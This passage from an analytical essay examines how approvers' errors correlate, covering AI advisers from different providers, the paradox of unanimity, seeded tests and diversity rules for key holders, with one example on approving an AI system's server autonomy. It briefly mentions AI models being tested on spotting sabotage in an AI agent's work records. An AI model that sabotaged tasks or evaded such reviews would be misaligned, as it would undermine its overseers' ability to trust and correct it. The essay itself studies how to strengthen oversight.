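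This is useful evidence that models can differ in ways that matter, and the 38 models include recent ones such as GPT-5.6. But a correlation of −0.22 leaves most of the variation between pairs unexplained. The result also depends on the shuffling correction, and without it the relationship ran slightly the other way. Tieman and Markou say they have not shown a cause, and they leave for future work whether choosing distant models makes a group more reliable.

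### Where mixing does help

Different models can give more accurate answers after discussion. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, answer questions alone and then discuss each one in a short chat until they agreed. The tasks were counting discs in a jar from a photograph, judging conference submissions, spotting sabotage in the records of an AI agent's work, and forecasting matches in the 2026 football World Cup. In all four, the agreed answer was more accurate than the average of the three models' first answers. For the discs, the error fell by 16%.

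The researchers then tested groups of three copies of the same model on the discs and some of the papers. Discussion did not improve these groups' results, which suggests that models from different companies do exchange useful information. The best single model still beat the mixed group on three of the four tasks, but the best model varied by task. Gemini was best on the discs and the football and worst at spotting sabotage. A mixed group protects against choosing the wrong model when nobody knows in advance which one is best for the task.

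Discussion helps a group's accuracy more than it helps an approval rule. When the models rated the agents' records again after discussing them, 417 of 447 ratings repeated the agreed figure exactly. If three approvers' AIs conferred before advising them, the approvers would get better advice than before, but all three would still get practically the same advice.

Combining people with AI is better supported than combining different AI systems. The evidence includes Berger and colleagues' medical datasets and Almeida and colleagues' mixed pairs of programs. Kohli found that how hard a case is for people explains little of the models' joint errors. People and models therefore seem to make mistakes on partly different cases, which may be why combining them helps. Spiro's comparison of forecasting topics suggests that this difference may be smaller in some subjects.

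### When three or five AIs agree

An organisation might instead show every approver the advice of several AIs. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond to such panels in an online experiment with 348 people in Japan. For each of 50 profiles, participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone would want a second date. They first answered alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and gave a final answer.

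The AIs were simple decision trees, each right on exactly 70% of cases, and GPT-4o worded their explanations. The experiment therefore shows how people react to agreement and disagreement, but not how often language models agree.

Consulting three AIs raised accuracy on two of the three tasks, for example from 70.6% to 73.7% on income, but consulting five did no better than consulting one. Whether the panel was unanimous mattered more than its size. The next table shows how often, on average, participants abandoned a correct initial answer when the single AI, or most of the panel, was wrong.

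| Wrong advice from | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 51% | 27% | 44% |
| All three AIs | 79% | 58% | 68% |
| Two AIs out of three | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| All five AIs | 80% | 42% | 56% |
| Four AIs out of five | 49% | 50% | 38% |
| Three AIs out of five | 32% | 16% | 33% |

A unanimous panel of three AIs was more persuasive than a single AI, even when the panel was wrong, and a split panel was slightly less persuasive than a single AI. Participants grew more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after a three-AI panel split. They also followed correct advice more often when it was unanimous, and unanimous panels were right more often, so deferring to them usually helped. Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone did not change accuracy.

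Approvers may mistake agreement between AIs for independent confirmation. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Showing all three approvers the same panel of models would also give them a common adviser again, one that is harder to resist when all its models are wrong in the same way. Visible dissent would help, since it makes people more likely to keep their own answer, but correlated models seldom dissent on the proposals where dissent matters most.

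### What a different provider for each key holder would buy

These measurements allow a rough estimate for three key holders who must all consent, each advised by a different company's AI. Suppose each AI still endorses 3% of harmful proposals and approvers respond to wrong endorsements as before. The pairwise correlation doesn't determine how often all three AIs are wrong together, so the table gives a range. The higher number applies if the AIs share a blind spot that fools them all, and the lower if their mistakes fall on a set of confusing proposals where each AI has the same independent chance of being fooled.

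| Error correlation between two AIs | Harmful proposals, out of 10,000, that all three approvers pass |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.4 |
| 0.16 (least similar pair in Kohli's study) | 6 to 25 |
| 0.39 (average pair) | 27 to 61 |
| 0.60 (most similar pair) | 59 to 93 |
| 1 (the same AI for everyone) | 154 |

Kohli's data suggest that real models fall between the two extremes. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of MNLI items. With the same average error rate and correlation, that figure would have been 16% if the models had a common blind spot and 0.5% under the most favourable pattern of errors.

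At the average correlation, using different providers prevents 60% to 80% of the joint wrong approvals that a single shared AI would cause, which is well worth the price of two more subscriptions. It still leaves about 70 to 160 times as many joint wrong approvals as independent AIs would. The estimate also uses a correlation measured in models that were wrong about a third of the time. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that more accurate models may be more alike, which would put an organisation in a lower row of the table.

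Using different providers would be worthwhile even if some were less accurate. With a correlation of 0.39 and a common blind spot, each of the three AIs could endorse about 7% of harmful proposals before the approvers did as badly as they would sharing one AI that endorses 3%. However, using different AIs would lead to more wrong refusals. If the AIs wrongly warn against 3% of sound proposals and approvers react to wrong warnings as they do to wrong endorsements, 5.9% of sound proposals are refused by at least one approver when they share an AI, and about 8% when they use different ones.

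Leaving one approver without an AI may prevent more wrongful approvals than adding providers. If that person wrongly approves 5% of harmful proposals, independently of the AIs, and the other two approvers share one AI, all three approve about 10 of every 10,000 harmful proposals, compared with 27 to 61 when each has a different AI. This advantage depends on the person's errors being unrelated to the AIs', and changing providers can't remove a blind spot that people and AIs share. If all three AIs endorse the 2% of harmful proposals that the approvers would pass unaided, replacing a shared AI with three different ones reduces the number approved from 251 to 200 per 10,000 at best.

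## How can anyone tell whether approvers err independently?

Few organisations know how often their approvers make the same mistakes, because they usually record only who consented to what. Competent approvers agree on most proposals whether or not their errors are independent, so a high rate of agreement proves little.

Suppose three approvers review the same proposals, a tenth of which are harmful, and each approves 5% of the harmful ones and 95% of the sound ones. If their errors are independent, all three give the same answer on 85.8% of proposals. If they share the 2% blind spot of the running example, the figure is 86.3%. Even someone who knew each approver's exact error rates would need about 31,000 decisions to have an 80% chance of telling the two cases apart by the rate of agreement.

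### What a unanimous approval proves

Let h be the share of proposals that are harmful, b the share of harmful proposals that all n approvers pass, and s the share of sound proposals that each approver passes. If approvers refuse sound proposals independently, the chance that a unanimously approved proposal is harmful is

$$\frac{h\,b}{h\,b+(1-h)\,s^{n}}$$

| Approvals, with no refusals | Chance of harm, independent errors | Chance of harm, 2% blind spot in common |
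|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 172 | 1 in 172 |
| 2 | 1 in 3,250 | 1 in 389 |
| 3 | 1 in 62,000 | 1 in 386 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 1 in 270 |
| 20 | practically 0 | 1 in 162 |

A reader who assumes independence will overestimate the reassurance from three signatures by a factor of about 160. In the last column, a proposal is slightly more likely to be harmful after the third signature than after the second, and more likely after twenty than after one. Nearly all the harmful proposals that two approvers have passed lie in the blind spot, so a third approver passes 95.7% of them, compared with 95% of sound proposals.

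Refusals also mean something different in the two groups. If errors are independent, a proposal that two approvers pass and one refuses is harmful with probability 1 in 172, compared with 1 in 62,000 for a unanimous approval. With the common blind spot, the split proposal is safer than the unanimous one, at 1 in 457 compared with 1 in 386, because the refusal shows that the proposal is outside the blind spot. This doesn't justify overruling the person who refused, who may have found a real flaw that the others can check. The result also depends on approvers refusing sound proposals independently. If they all refused the same sound proposals, the chance of harm would settle at about 1 in 430 however many people signed.

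### The paradox of unanimity

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses how agreement can become evidence that something has gone wrong, an effect since known as the paradox of unanimity. Its main example is a police line-up. In earlier experiments, 48% of witnesses failed to pick out the culprit, and when the culprit was absent, 80% picked somebody. An innocent suspect in a line-up of six therefore has about a 13% chance of being picked. Gunn and colleagues assume that one line-up in 100 is badly biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that every witness in such a line-up has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

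If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. A fourth lowers it, and with ten the probability is only about 59%. It never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten are still weaker evidence of guilt than three.

The effect is much stronger among witnesses than among approvers because unbiased witnesses recognise a culprit only about half the time. Ten unbiased witnesses would hardly ever all recognise the culprit, so when ten do, bias is the better explanation. Approvers pass most sound proposals, so a long run of consents is normal and is only weak evidence of bias.

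Gunn and colleagues connect their result to the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted the defendant if all of them voted to convict. They consider the rule statistically sound, though they concede that judges who talk to one another do not vote independently and that their exact curves are probably wrong. An organisation that requires every approver's consent can't copy the rule, because every proposal it approves has unanimous support.

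Their last example involves a computer that repeats the same check. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly passes a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the chance of a wrong pass to 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a memory fault could make the program accept every number, and the researchers put the chance of such a fault over a month at f = 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. After k rounds, the chance of a wrong pass is

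$$4^{-k}(1-f)+f$$

This has the same form as the joint error rate of approvers with a blind spot, with f in place of the 2%. More rounds cannot reduce it below f, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended rate. Error-correcting memory reduces it by removing the common cause.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People who read a file with several signatures may not notice that the signers relied on the same evidence. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested this by paying participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but imprecise estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A with B, A with C and A with D, from which they could calculate the other three estimates.

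In one task the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where each of the last three numbers is the average of computer A's 12 and another computer's number. Someone who averages these four gets 9.88 and gives computer A's number a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, although both groups had the same information, knew exactly how the computers had produced it and had answered questions to show that they understood.

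Enke and Zimmermann scored participants on a scale from 0, for using the information correctly, to 1, for treating every message as independent. The median participant who saw the overlapping messages scored 0.68, though most people scored near 0 or 1. Tripling the payment made people spend longer on the task but hardly changed the median score, which was 0.65. In a simpler version, with two computers and one average, the median score was 0. Most people also answered correctly when they saw both the overlapping and the separate versions, which drew their attention to the overlap.

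Most participants could therefore do the arithmetic, but many did not notice that it was necessary. A manager reading three signatures has a harder problem, because the file may not show where the signers' evidence overlaps. Recording next to each signature what the approver relied on would at least make the overlap visible.

Agreement can also be evidence against the option agreed on, which is harder still to recognise. *Too Good to be True* (Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas, 2020), a plan registered before data collection, describes an experiment in which people guess whether an urn is red or blue after seeing three balls. Three of the five balls in each urn match its colour. If the urn is red, there is also a 50% chance that all three balls shown are blue, whatever the urn contains. Seeing two blue balls and a red one makes a blue urn 75% likely, but seeing three blue balls makes it only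 29% likely, because a red urn produces that result more often. People who treat the balls as independent draws will be more confident in blue when all three are blue, although the urn is then usually red.

*Too Good to Be True* (2026) reports that participants did poorly overall and that groups were about as accurate as individuals. Asking a committee to interpret the signatures is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

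### Too little disagreement

If independent approvers sometimes disagree by chance, a group that almost never does may be hiding a common cause. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie work out how much disagreement to expect in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. For K independent advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance that at least two are on each side is

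$$1-q^{K-1}(Kp+q)-p^{K-1}(Kq+p)$$

Disagreement is normal even in a very reliable group. If 20 advisers err independently and each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases.

The formula gives 95% for 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. In the researchers' simulations, this fell to 82.5% when the hidden variables behind the answers had a correlation of 0.2, and to 63% when the correlation was 0.5. Independent groups of nine and seven advisers would show about the same percentages. The researchers call the shortfall a dissent deficit and propose it as a sign of dependence, but they have not yet tested it on real panels.

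If three approvers err independently and each is right with probability p, the chance that they disagree on a proposal is 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³. For approvers who are right 95% of the time, this is 14.3%, so they have only a 1% chance of going through 30 proposals without disagreeing. If they do, there is reason to ask whether the second and third are copying the first. But if each is right 99.5% of the time, the chance of 30 proposals without a disagreement is 64%, so the test requires a good estimate of each approver's accuracy. It also requires the first decisions that people reached alone, since a log kept after discussion will contain few refusals.

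Sasahara and colleagues warn of two other explanations for a shortage of dissent. One is unequal accuracy, since a single weak adviser may be the only one who ever dissents. The other is variation in difficulty. If advisers are right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% of the time on the other half, their average accuracy is still 70%, but 14 independent advisers split in only 73% of cases instead of 95%. Dependence can also increase disagreement. In one of their constructed examples, four positively correlated advisers split two against two in 40% of cases, compared with 26% under independence.

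Adjusting for the difficulty of proposals makes sense when an organisation wants to find out whether approvers copy one another, but it is a mistake when estimating how many harmful proposals all of them will pass, because proposals that are hard for everyone also cause joint errors.

The running example is difficult for this method because its approvers disagree on 13.7% of all proposals, close to the 14.3% expected if they were independent. The gap is much larger among harmful proposals, 8.7% compared with 14.3%, but the organisation doesn't know which proposals are harmful.

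### Seeded tests

An organization knows which proposals are harmful when it has written them itself. In a seeded test, it sends approvers a proposal it knows to be harmful or sound through the normal channel, without telling them it is a test. Airports use a similar method called threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. This measures each screener separately. Measuring whether approvers' errors are dependent requires every approver to judge the same test proposals alone. Someone also has to stop a harmful proposal from going ahead if they all approve it.

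The results then give the error correlation for each pair. If two approvers err at different rates, e₁ and e₂, and err together at rate b, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{b-e_1e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}$$

The designers should also count how often all the approvers err at once, because pairwise correlations don't determine that number. The next table gives the average results of 1,000 harmful tests.

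| Errors in 1,000 harmful tests | Independent errors | 2% blind spot in common |
|---|---|---|
| By each approver | 50 | 50 |
| By any given pair together | 2.5 | 21 |
| By all three together | 0.1 | 20 |

The bottom row separates the two groups most clearly. Kohli made the same comparison for AI models. Tests that use sound proposals are also useful, since they measure how often approvers wrongly refuse and stop approvers from learning that any strange proposal is a test.

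### How many tests are enough?

Few organisations could test approvers on 1,000 harmful proposals, and smaller samples give uncertain results. If two approvers jointly pass 2.1% of harmful proposals, 100 tests have a 12% chance of producing no joint failures. The estimated correlation is also unstable. If each approver errs five times in 100 tests, the estimate is 0.16 with one joint error and 0.58 with three, while the true value is 0.39.

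A hundred tests can still detect a large common blind spot. The three approvers in the running example have an 87% chance of all failing the same test at least once, while independent approvers with the same error rates have a 1.2% chance. One such failure is strong evidence of a common cause, and the testers can then ask the three what misled them. For a pair, 300 tests are better, because three or more joint failures would occur about 95% of the time with the blind spot and 4% without it.

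Ruling out small joint error rates is much harder. If n tests produce no joint failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the joint error rate is about 3/n. After 100 tests without a joint failure, the limit is 3%, which is worse than the running example. If a tenth of proposals are harmful, a 3% joint error rate means that about 1 in 260 unanimously approved proposals is harmful. Showing that approvers jointly pass no more than 1 in 10,000 harmful proposals takes about 30,000 tests without a joint failure, or about 47,000 if one occurs. At ten minutes a test, 30,000 tests would take each approver 5,000 hours, or nearly three working years.

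An AI reviewer could judge 30,000 proposals quickly, but someone would still have to produce them. Thousands of slight variations on a few hundred ideas would mostly repeat the same tests.

The tests also cover only the errors their designers think of. Designers who had the same training as the approvers may share their blind spots and never test for them. Approvers may also become more alert if they know that tests are common, since Swain and Guttmann report that inspectors find a smaller share of defects when defects are rare. Both problems make the measured joint error rate too low.

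### Why testing cannot establish independence

The same difficulty arose in testing life-critical software. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers systems that must fail no more than about once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, waiting for one failure would take more than a million years of testing, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

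Engineers hoped to avoid this impossible test by testing separately written programs one at a time and multiplying their failure rates. If each of three programs fails on one run in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 3 runs in a trillion. Engineers can measure the first rate, but they get the second only by assuming independence. If that assumption is false, the joint rate is unknown and could be as high as the individual rate, so they would need the impossible test to measure it.

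No feasible experiment can confirm that failures are independent when they are extremely rare. In Butler and Finelli's example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably produce no joint failure. The testers will then conclude that the programs are independent and believe the system to be more than 300 times as reliable as it is. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence where failures are common enough to observe. A mathematical model of joint errors cannot replace testing where failures are rare, because researchers could check the model only against systems that fail often.

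Fixing each fault as it appears also brings diminishing returns. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six versions. They estimated that about 17 faults would have to be removed before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last would take 42 years even with tests running at 1,000 times normal speed. Training approvers after each failed test should likewise remove the largest shared blind spots first and leave the rare ones, which take longest to find.

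Their argument concerns what experiments and statistics can establish, whether testers only count a program's failures or also model how several versions fail together. It does not rule out learning about dependence in other ways. They accept that independence is a reasonable assumption for hardware failures when components have separate power supplies and electrical isolation, and engineers can check for both by inspecting the wiring. There is no equivalent inspection for reasoning errors, though someone can check whether two approvers read the same briefing.

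### Proposals unlike any test

Approvers do not need to be as reliable as flight software, but they reach the limit on testing much sooner, because they judge only hundreds of proposals, while a program can run a million times. Irreversible decisions make the problem worse. Tests measure error rates only for proposals like those tested, and a decision to give an AI system a new kind of authority may resemble none of them. Three approvers with excellent records on payments could all misjudge that decision for the same reason, and no one could predict this from those records.

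Multiplying the approvers' individual error rates would be unwise for such a decision, however good their test results. A more defensible estimate starts from the joint error rate that the tests could not rule out and raises it to allow for novelty, though the size of the increase is a matter of judgment. The organisation can also look for common causes directly by having each approver list, before signing, the documents, people and tools they relied on. If all three list the same summary, the organisation can see without running 30,000 tests that an error in it could mislead them all.

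## Which diversity requirements for key holders reduce shared errors?

If approvers list the same briefing, screen or adviser among their sources, an organisation can require some of them to use a different one. This reduces shared errors only if the approvers then miss different problems. Two people can differ in age, profession and employer and still approve the same harmful proposals.

### Partial overlap

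Return to the two approvers who each have a 2% blind spot and err independently on 3.06% of other harmful proposals. If a fraction w of each blind spot overlaps with the other, both approvers pass a share of harmful proposals equal to

$$0.02\,w + 0.04\,(1-w)\times 0.0306 + (0.96+0.02\,w)\times 0.0306^{2}$$

The three terms cover proposals that fall in both blind spots, in only one, and in neither. In the earlier table of overlaps, halving a complete overlap reduces the joint error rate only from 2.1% to 1.15%, which is still over four times the rate for independent approvers. Almost nine-tenths of the remaining joint errors come from the half that still overlaps.

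Approvers usually share several causes of error, so removing one may leave most of the overlap in place. If a common briefing accounts for a quarter of the overlap, briefing one approver separately can lower the joint error rate from 2.1% to 1.6% at best. An organisation should therefore first look for the largest cause, which may not be the most visible one.

The threshold rule determines how many approvers must be free of a common cause of error. Under a k-of-n rule, n − k + 1 refusals block a proposal, so one independent approver is enough under unanimity, but a 4-of-5 rule needs two. The next table gives results for five key holders, some of whom share a blind spot covering 2% of harmful proposals. The others err independently on 5% of all harmful proposals.

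| Key holders outside the blind spot | Harmful proposals, out of 10,000, that pass under a 4-of-5 rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 1.6 |

A single independent member does not help here, because the other four can approve without that person. With two independent members, a proposal in the others' shared blind spot passes only if at least one of the two also errs, which happens 9.75% of the time.

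Some blockchain networks already use this count. A rollup is a network that processes transactions separately and posts the results to Ethereum. Software proves the results correct, and a group of key holders called a security council can override it if it has a bug. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Ethereum's co-founder Buterin (2025) describes a standard that requires at least six of eight members to approve an override. At least three members, enough to block it, must come from outside the organisation that runs the network.

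Buterin calculates that if each of the eight members fails independently 10% of the time, six or more fail together 0.0023% of the time. He warns that real members can fail for a common reason. A 1% chance of something that misleads all eight raises the figure to about 1%, more than 400 times as high. He considers the rule about outsiders "still far from perfect" against such failures.

### Separate evidence

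The most precise rule on separate evidence applies to computers. Before a certificate authority issues the certificate that lets browsers recognise a genuine website, it checks that the applicant controls the domain name. An attacker who diverts internet traffic can make this check succeed falsely, and repeating it from the same place may give the same false result. The CA/Browser Forum (2024), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, therefore introduced checks from several network locations.

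Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the locations must be at least 500 km apart, and none may reuse another's results. For example, they can't share a stored copy of the internet's address records, because an attacker who corrupted the copy would mislead them all. The required number of remote locations, in addition to the authority's main one, rises in steps.

| From | Remote locations | Conditions |
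|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | The authority may issue the certificate despite disagreement |
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | At most one may disagree |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | At most one may disagree, and those that agree must span two of the internet's regional registries |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | The same |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | The same |

An attacker who has deceived the main location must therefore now deceive at least three of the four remote ones too. The ban on shared records matters as much as the distances, because five distant checks that consulted one corrupted copy would be no more reliable than one. The rule does not address other common causes of error. The locations may all use the same hosting company, and if they all run the same checking software, a bug in it could affect them all. The geographic requirement has also caused doubt. Two weeks before the March 2026 step, Bonjean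 (2026), in *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC*, asked the Forum to clarify the condition about regional registries.

The equivalent rule for key holders is that enough of them to block a proposal must get the decisive facts independently of the person proposing it. One might telephone the supplier on a number from an old contract, and another might check the bank's own record. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. For example, the atomic energy agency recognised the Niger forgeries once it saw the documents themselves. The Forum claims only that its process "can improve protection" against diverted traffic.

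### Separate displays and tools

Bybit's signers needed a way to see what they were signing without relying on the screen they had in common. The problem is widespread. According to *Trillion Dollar Security*, a review of Ethereum's weaknesses, users routinely approve transactions "blindly" because their software shows raw data that they cannot interpret. A hardware device that displays the same raw data adds little as a check, because signers cannot interpret it there either.

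Security councils have more experience than most organisations in choosing key holders to reduce shared errors. L2BEAT, which rates rollups, has first-hand knowledge of several councils and compares them in *Security Councils in Practice* (2026). Voters on the Arbitrum network now choose members mainly for their ability to check proposals independently, and almost all the members run their own checking tools. The *Security Council Election Process* of Everclear, another blockchain project, requires candidates to be able to read code and spot vulnerabilities.

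The best evidence that such checks catch honest mistakes comes from Scroll, a rollup whose council has since dissolved. The Scroll team prepared each upgrade, along with a guide and tools for verifying it. Most council members verified the upgrades. They often found typing errors and bugs in the guides, and they once found a mistake in the permissions that the team had to correct before the upgrade went ahead. L2BEAT doesn't report how many mistakes they missed, so the checks' success rate is unknown.

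Scroll's members relied partly on tools from the team they were checking, which is the kind of common cause a diversity rule should remove. But L2BEAT thinks the tools led more members to check at all, because auditing someone else's tool takes less time than building one. On Taiko, a rollup whose council lacks tools of its own, members find some proposals hard to verify. A sensible rule is to give every member the common tool and require a blocking group to use something else as well.

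### Different advisers and methods

For AI advice, the requirement is that a blocking group records its decisions before consulting any AI. The measurements of correlated errors between companies' models suggest that giving each key holder a different AI provider helps less.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers a case in which the AI makes the proposal. Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a public place, until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule applies from 2 December 2027, after an amendment in July 2026 postponed it from August 2026. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate.

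Article 14(5) does not explicitly require a blind check. Recital 73 of the Act allows the system's operator to be one of the two people and suggests that it may be enough for the system to log their separate verifications. Both people also start from the same match, which the computer chose because the faces look alike, much as the fingerprint search chose Mayfield. A stricter version would show one person several similar faces without revealing which face the system picked.

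Nuclear regulators require different methods, and they choose which differences they need by analysing what could fail together. Preckshot (1994), in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a way to find weaknesses that could let one fault defeat several protections at once. It distinguishes six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, human, signal and software. A later report for the NRC, NUREG/CR-7007, helps engineers choose a combination, but only after an analysis of this kind has shown that they need one. The NRC's current guidance, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), addresses hidden design defects as a source of common failure.

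An organisation choosing key holders should first identify what could mislead all of them, then choose people who differ in a way that removes that shared cause of error. This is more likely to work than hiring a varied group and hoping that it covers the causes.

Canada's nuclear regulator required each power reactor to have two independent and diverse shutdown systems, according to a 1997 National Academies report. The regulator warned that using software for similar purposes in both systems could compromise the diversity of their designs. It wanted designers to add other differences, such as separate sensors, different functions and different timing. Key holders could similarly answer different questions. One might check whether a proposal does what its author claims, while another works out the worst it could do and who would be able to stop it.

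In *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, Buterin makes the same case for the software that proves a rollup's results. He argues that two fundamentally different systems are much less likely to have exploitable bugs at once than two of the same kind. He also considers two similar systems acceptable if they play different roles, because he thinks it is much less likely that one accepts a false result while the other rejects a true one than that both accept false results. He bases this on how the systems work and gives no measurements. The experiments with programs suggest that changing the method can give programs different blind spots, while changing the programming language usually does little.

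### Different employers and incentives

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* currently requires a security council to have at least eight participants and a 75% threshold. Members should be "decentralized and diverse enough", possibly from different companies and jurisdictions, and several keys belonging to one entity count as one.

An earlier version of the rule required at least half the members to come from outside the organisation, and at least two outsiders to agree to any decision. Donno points out in *深度解读 L2 Stages 框架与安全委员会新标准*, a Chinese translation of L2BEAT's explanation for the change, that anyone who corrupted two outsiders could push a harmful upgrade through, however large the council was. Donno also says members of one organisation or legal jurisdiction are hard to treat as independent because the same authorities can pressure all of them. L2BEAT found no objective test for diversity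 that would cover every case, so it judges each council individually.

Some networks still include the outside blocking group when they describe the standard. *Security Council*, the page where the rollup Base presents its key holders, lists it among the requirements. Nine of 12 entities must approve an upgrade, and 11 are independent of Coinbase, the company behind Base. They come from several countries, and each represents a separate organisation or only themselves. But the selection criteria include "strong alignment with Base's mission and values". Several members run products on Base, and others include a former Coinbase lawyer and a former core contributor to Base. These people don't take orders from Coinbase, but many have reasons to want its upgrades to succeed, so they may all read an ambiguous risk too favourably.

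The rule about affiliation is stricter for the keys that protect the internet's domain name system. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* excludes anyone from the three organisations that help manage the system's top level, and the representatives are unpaid. According to ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014), at least three of the 21 representatives attended each of the four ceremonies held every year, alongside staff, auditors and other witnesses. The representatives give access to the secure materials and attest that everyone followed the procedure.

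IANA uses community representatives to increase public confidence in the system, as its *Trusted Community Representatives* explains. The representatives don't decide whether a proposal is wise, so their good record shows little about whether outsiders catch errors of judgment. The rules for security councils also mainly address collusion, coercion and legal pressure.

Requiring key holders to have different employers may still reduce honest mistakes, because colleagues hear the same internal account of a project and may be worse off if they delay it. A useful requirement would cover pay, reporting lines and personal stakes as well as employer. Compliance is hard to verify. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, a proposal on Arbitrum's forum, notes that identity checks confirm who members are but cannot ensure that they act for themselves.

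### Order and timing

The best-tested diversity requirement is the blind check. After the Mayfield error, the FBI's laboratory adopted blind verification for some fingerprint cases, as its outside specialists had recommended. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. Five examiners made false identifications, and no two made the same one, so a second examiner working separately would have caught them all. Examiners also wrongly excluded 7.5% of true matches, and a separate second examination would have caught most of these errors.

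The study found few false identifications, so it cannot rule out rare pairs of prints that fool almost everyone. The Mayfield case may have involved such a pair, and a blind check cannot make a misleading print easier to read.

A deadline can also affect every key holder at once. L2BEAT warns that emergencies impair members' ability to scrutinise a proposal. An organisation can require a minimum time between proposal and decision and forbid later signers from seeing earlier signatures during that time.

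It also needs a rule for proposals that are resubmitted after a refusal. Certificate authorities may retry a failed check as often as they like, provided that they start afresh and do not count earlier successes. Unlimited retries would be dangerous for key holders. Under the 4-of-5 rule with two people outside the blind spot, a harmful proposal in the blind spot has a 9.75% chance of passing. If its author submits it five times unchanged and the two outsiders judge it afresh and independently each time, the chance that it passes at least once is 40%. A refused proposal should therefore return only with a record of what has changed and why people refused it.

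### Do different kinds of people have different blind spots?

Organisations often look for demographic or professional variety because it is easy to see. *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (Horwitz and Horwitz, 2007), which combined earlier research on work teams, found that task-related differences, such as expertise and education, were associated with better performance, while differences in characteristics such as age, sex and race had no significant relationship with it. Better performance does not necessarily mean fewer shared errors, because discussion can improve a team's results even if its members' first judgments are wrong about the same things.

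Professional background probably matters most when it changes what a key holder examines. A lawyer who reads the contract and an engineer who reads the server logs have different evidence. If both read the same two-page summary, their degrees may make little difference. Different backgrounds did not prevent shared errors in the missile-program experiment, where an experienced professional's program failed on some of the same inputs as that of a student thousands of miles away.

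Demographic variety can reduce shared errors when people know different things about whom a decision will affect. A wheelchair user may notice that an automated transport system has no safe fallback for passengers who cannot use stairs. There are also good reasons for mixed groups unrelated to error rates. But an organisation cannot tell from key holders' demographics alone whether their errors are independent or whether they all see the same evidence.

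### Five key holders and an AI system

Suppose an AI system manages a company's servers, and an engineer approves each change it proposes. Five key holders must decide whether the system may make changes without prior human approval, and four must consent.

By default, key holders would have nearly everything in common. The table pairs each common cause of error with a requirement. Where it mentions two key holders, that is the minimum number that can block a 4-of-5 decision.

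| Shared by default | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The developer's test results | Two key holders choose their own tests, including cases that the developer did not design, and read the raw logs |
| One briefing from the project team | Two read the incident reports and the full list of permissions before any briefing, and someone outside the project writes the case against |
| Similar AI assistants | Two consult no AI before recording a decision, and the others use different providers |
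| One approval page | Two read the settings in the system that enforces them, and all five write down what they believe they are allowing |
| One employer and one launch date | Two work outside the project and gain nothing from its approval |
| One meeting, with the head of engineering speaking first | All five record a decision and their reasons before the meeting |

The two people can differ from row to row. Spreading the work also makes the other three less likely to leave the whole judgment to them.

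Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 harmful proposals would fool all five key holders by default. Of these, 100 have flaws that the developer's tests miss, 40 have flaws that the briefing omits, 30 win a wrong endorsement from every AI assistant, and 30 depend on facts that nobody has. These invented numbers illustrate where the diversity requirements matter.

If two key holders escape each of the first three causes, and each still errs independently on 5% of the proposals that the others miss because of that cause, the group passes about 47 harmful proposals instead of 200. If the company meets every requirement except separate testing, the group passes about 137. If only one key holder escapes each cause, the group still passes 200.

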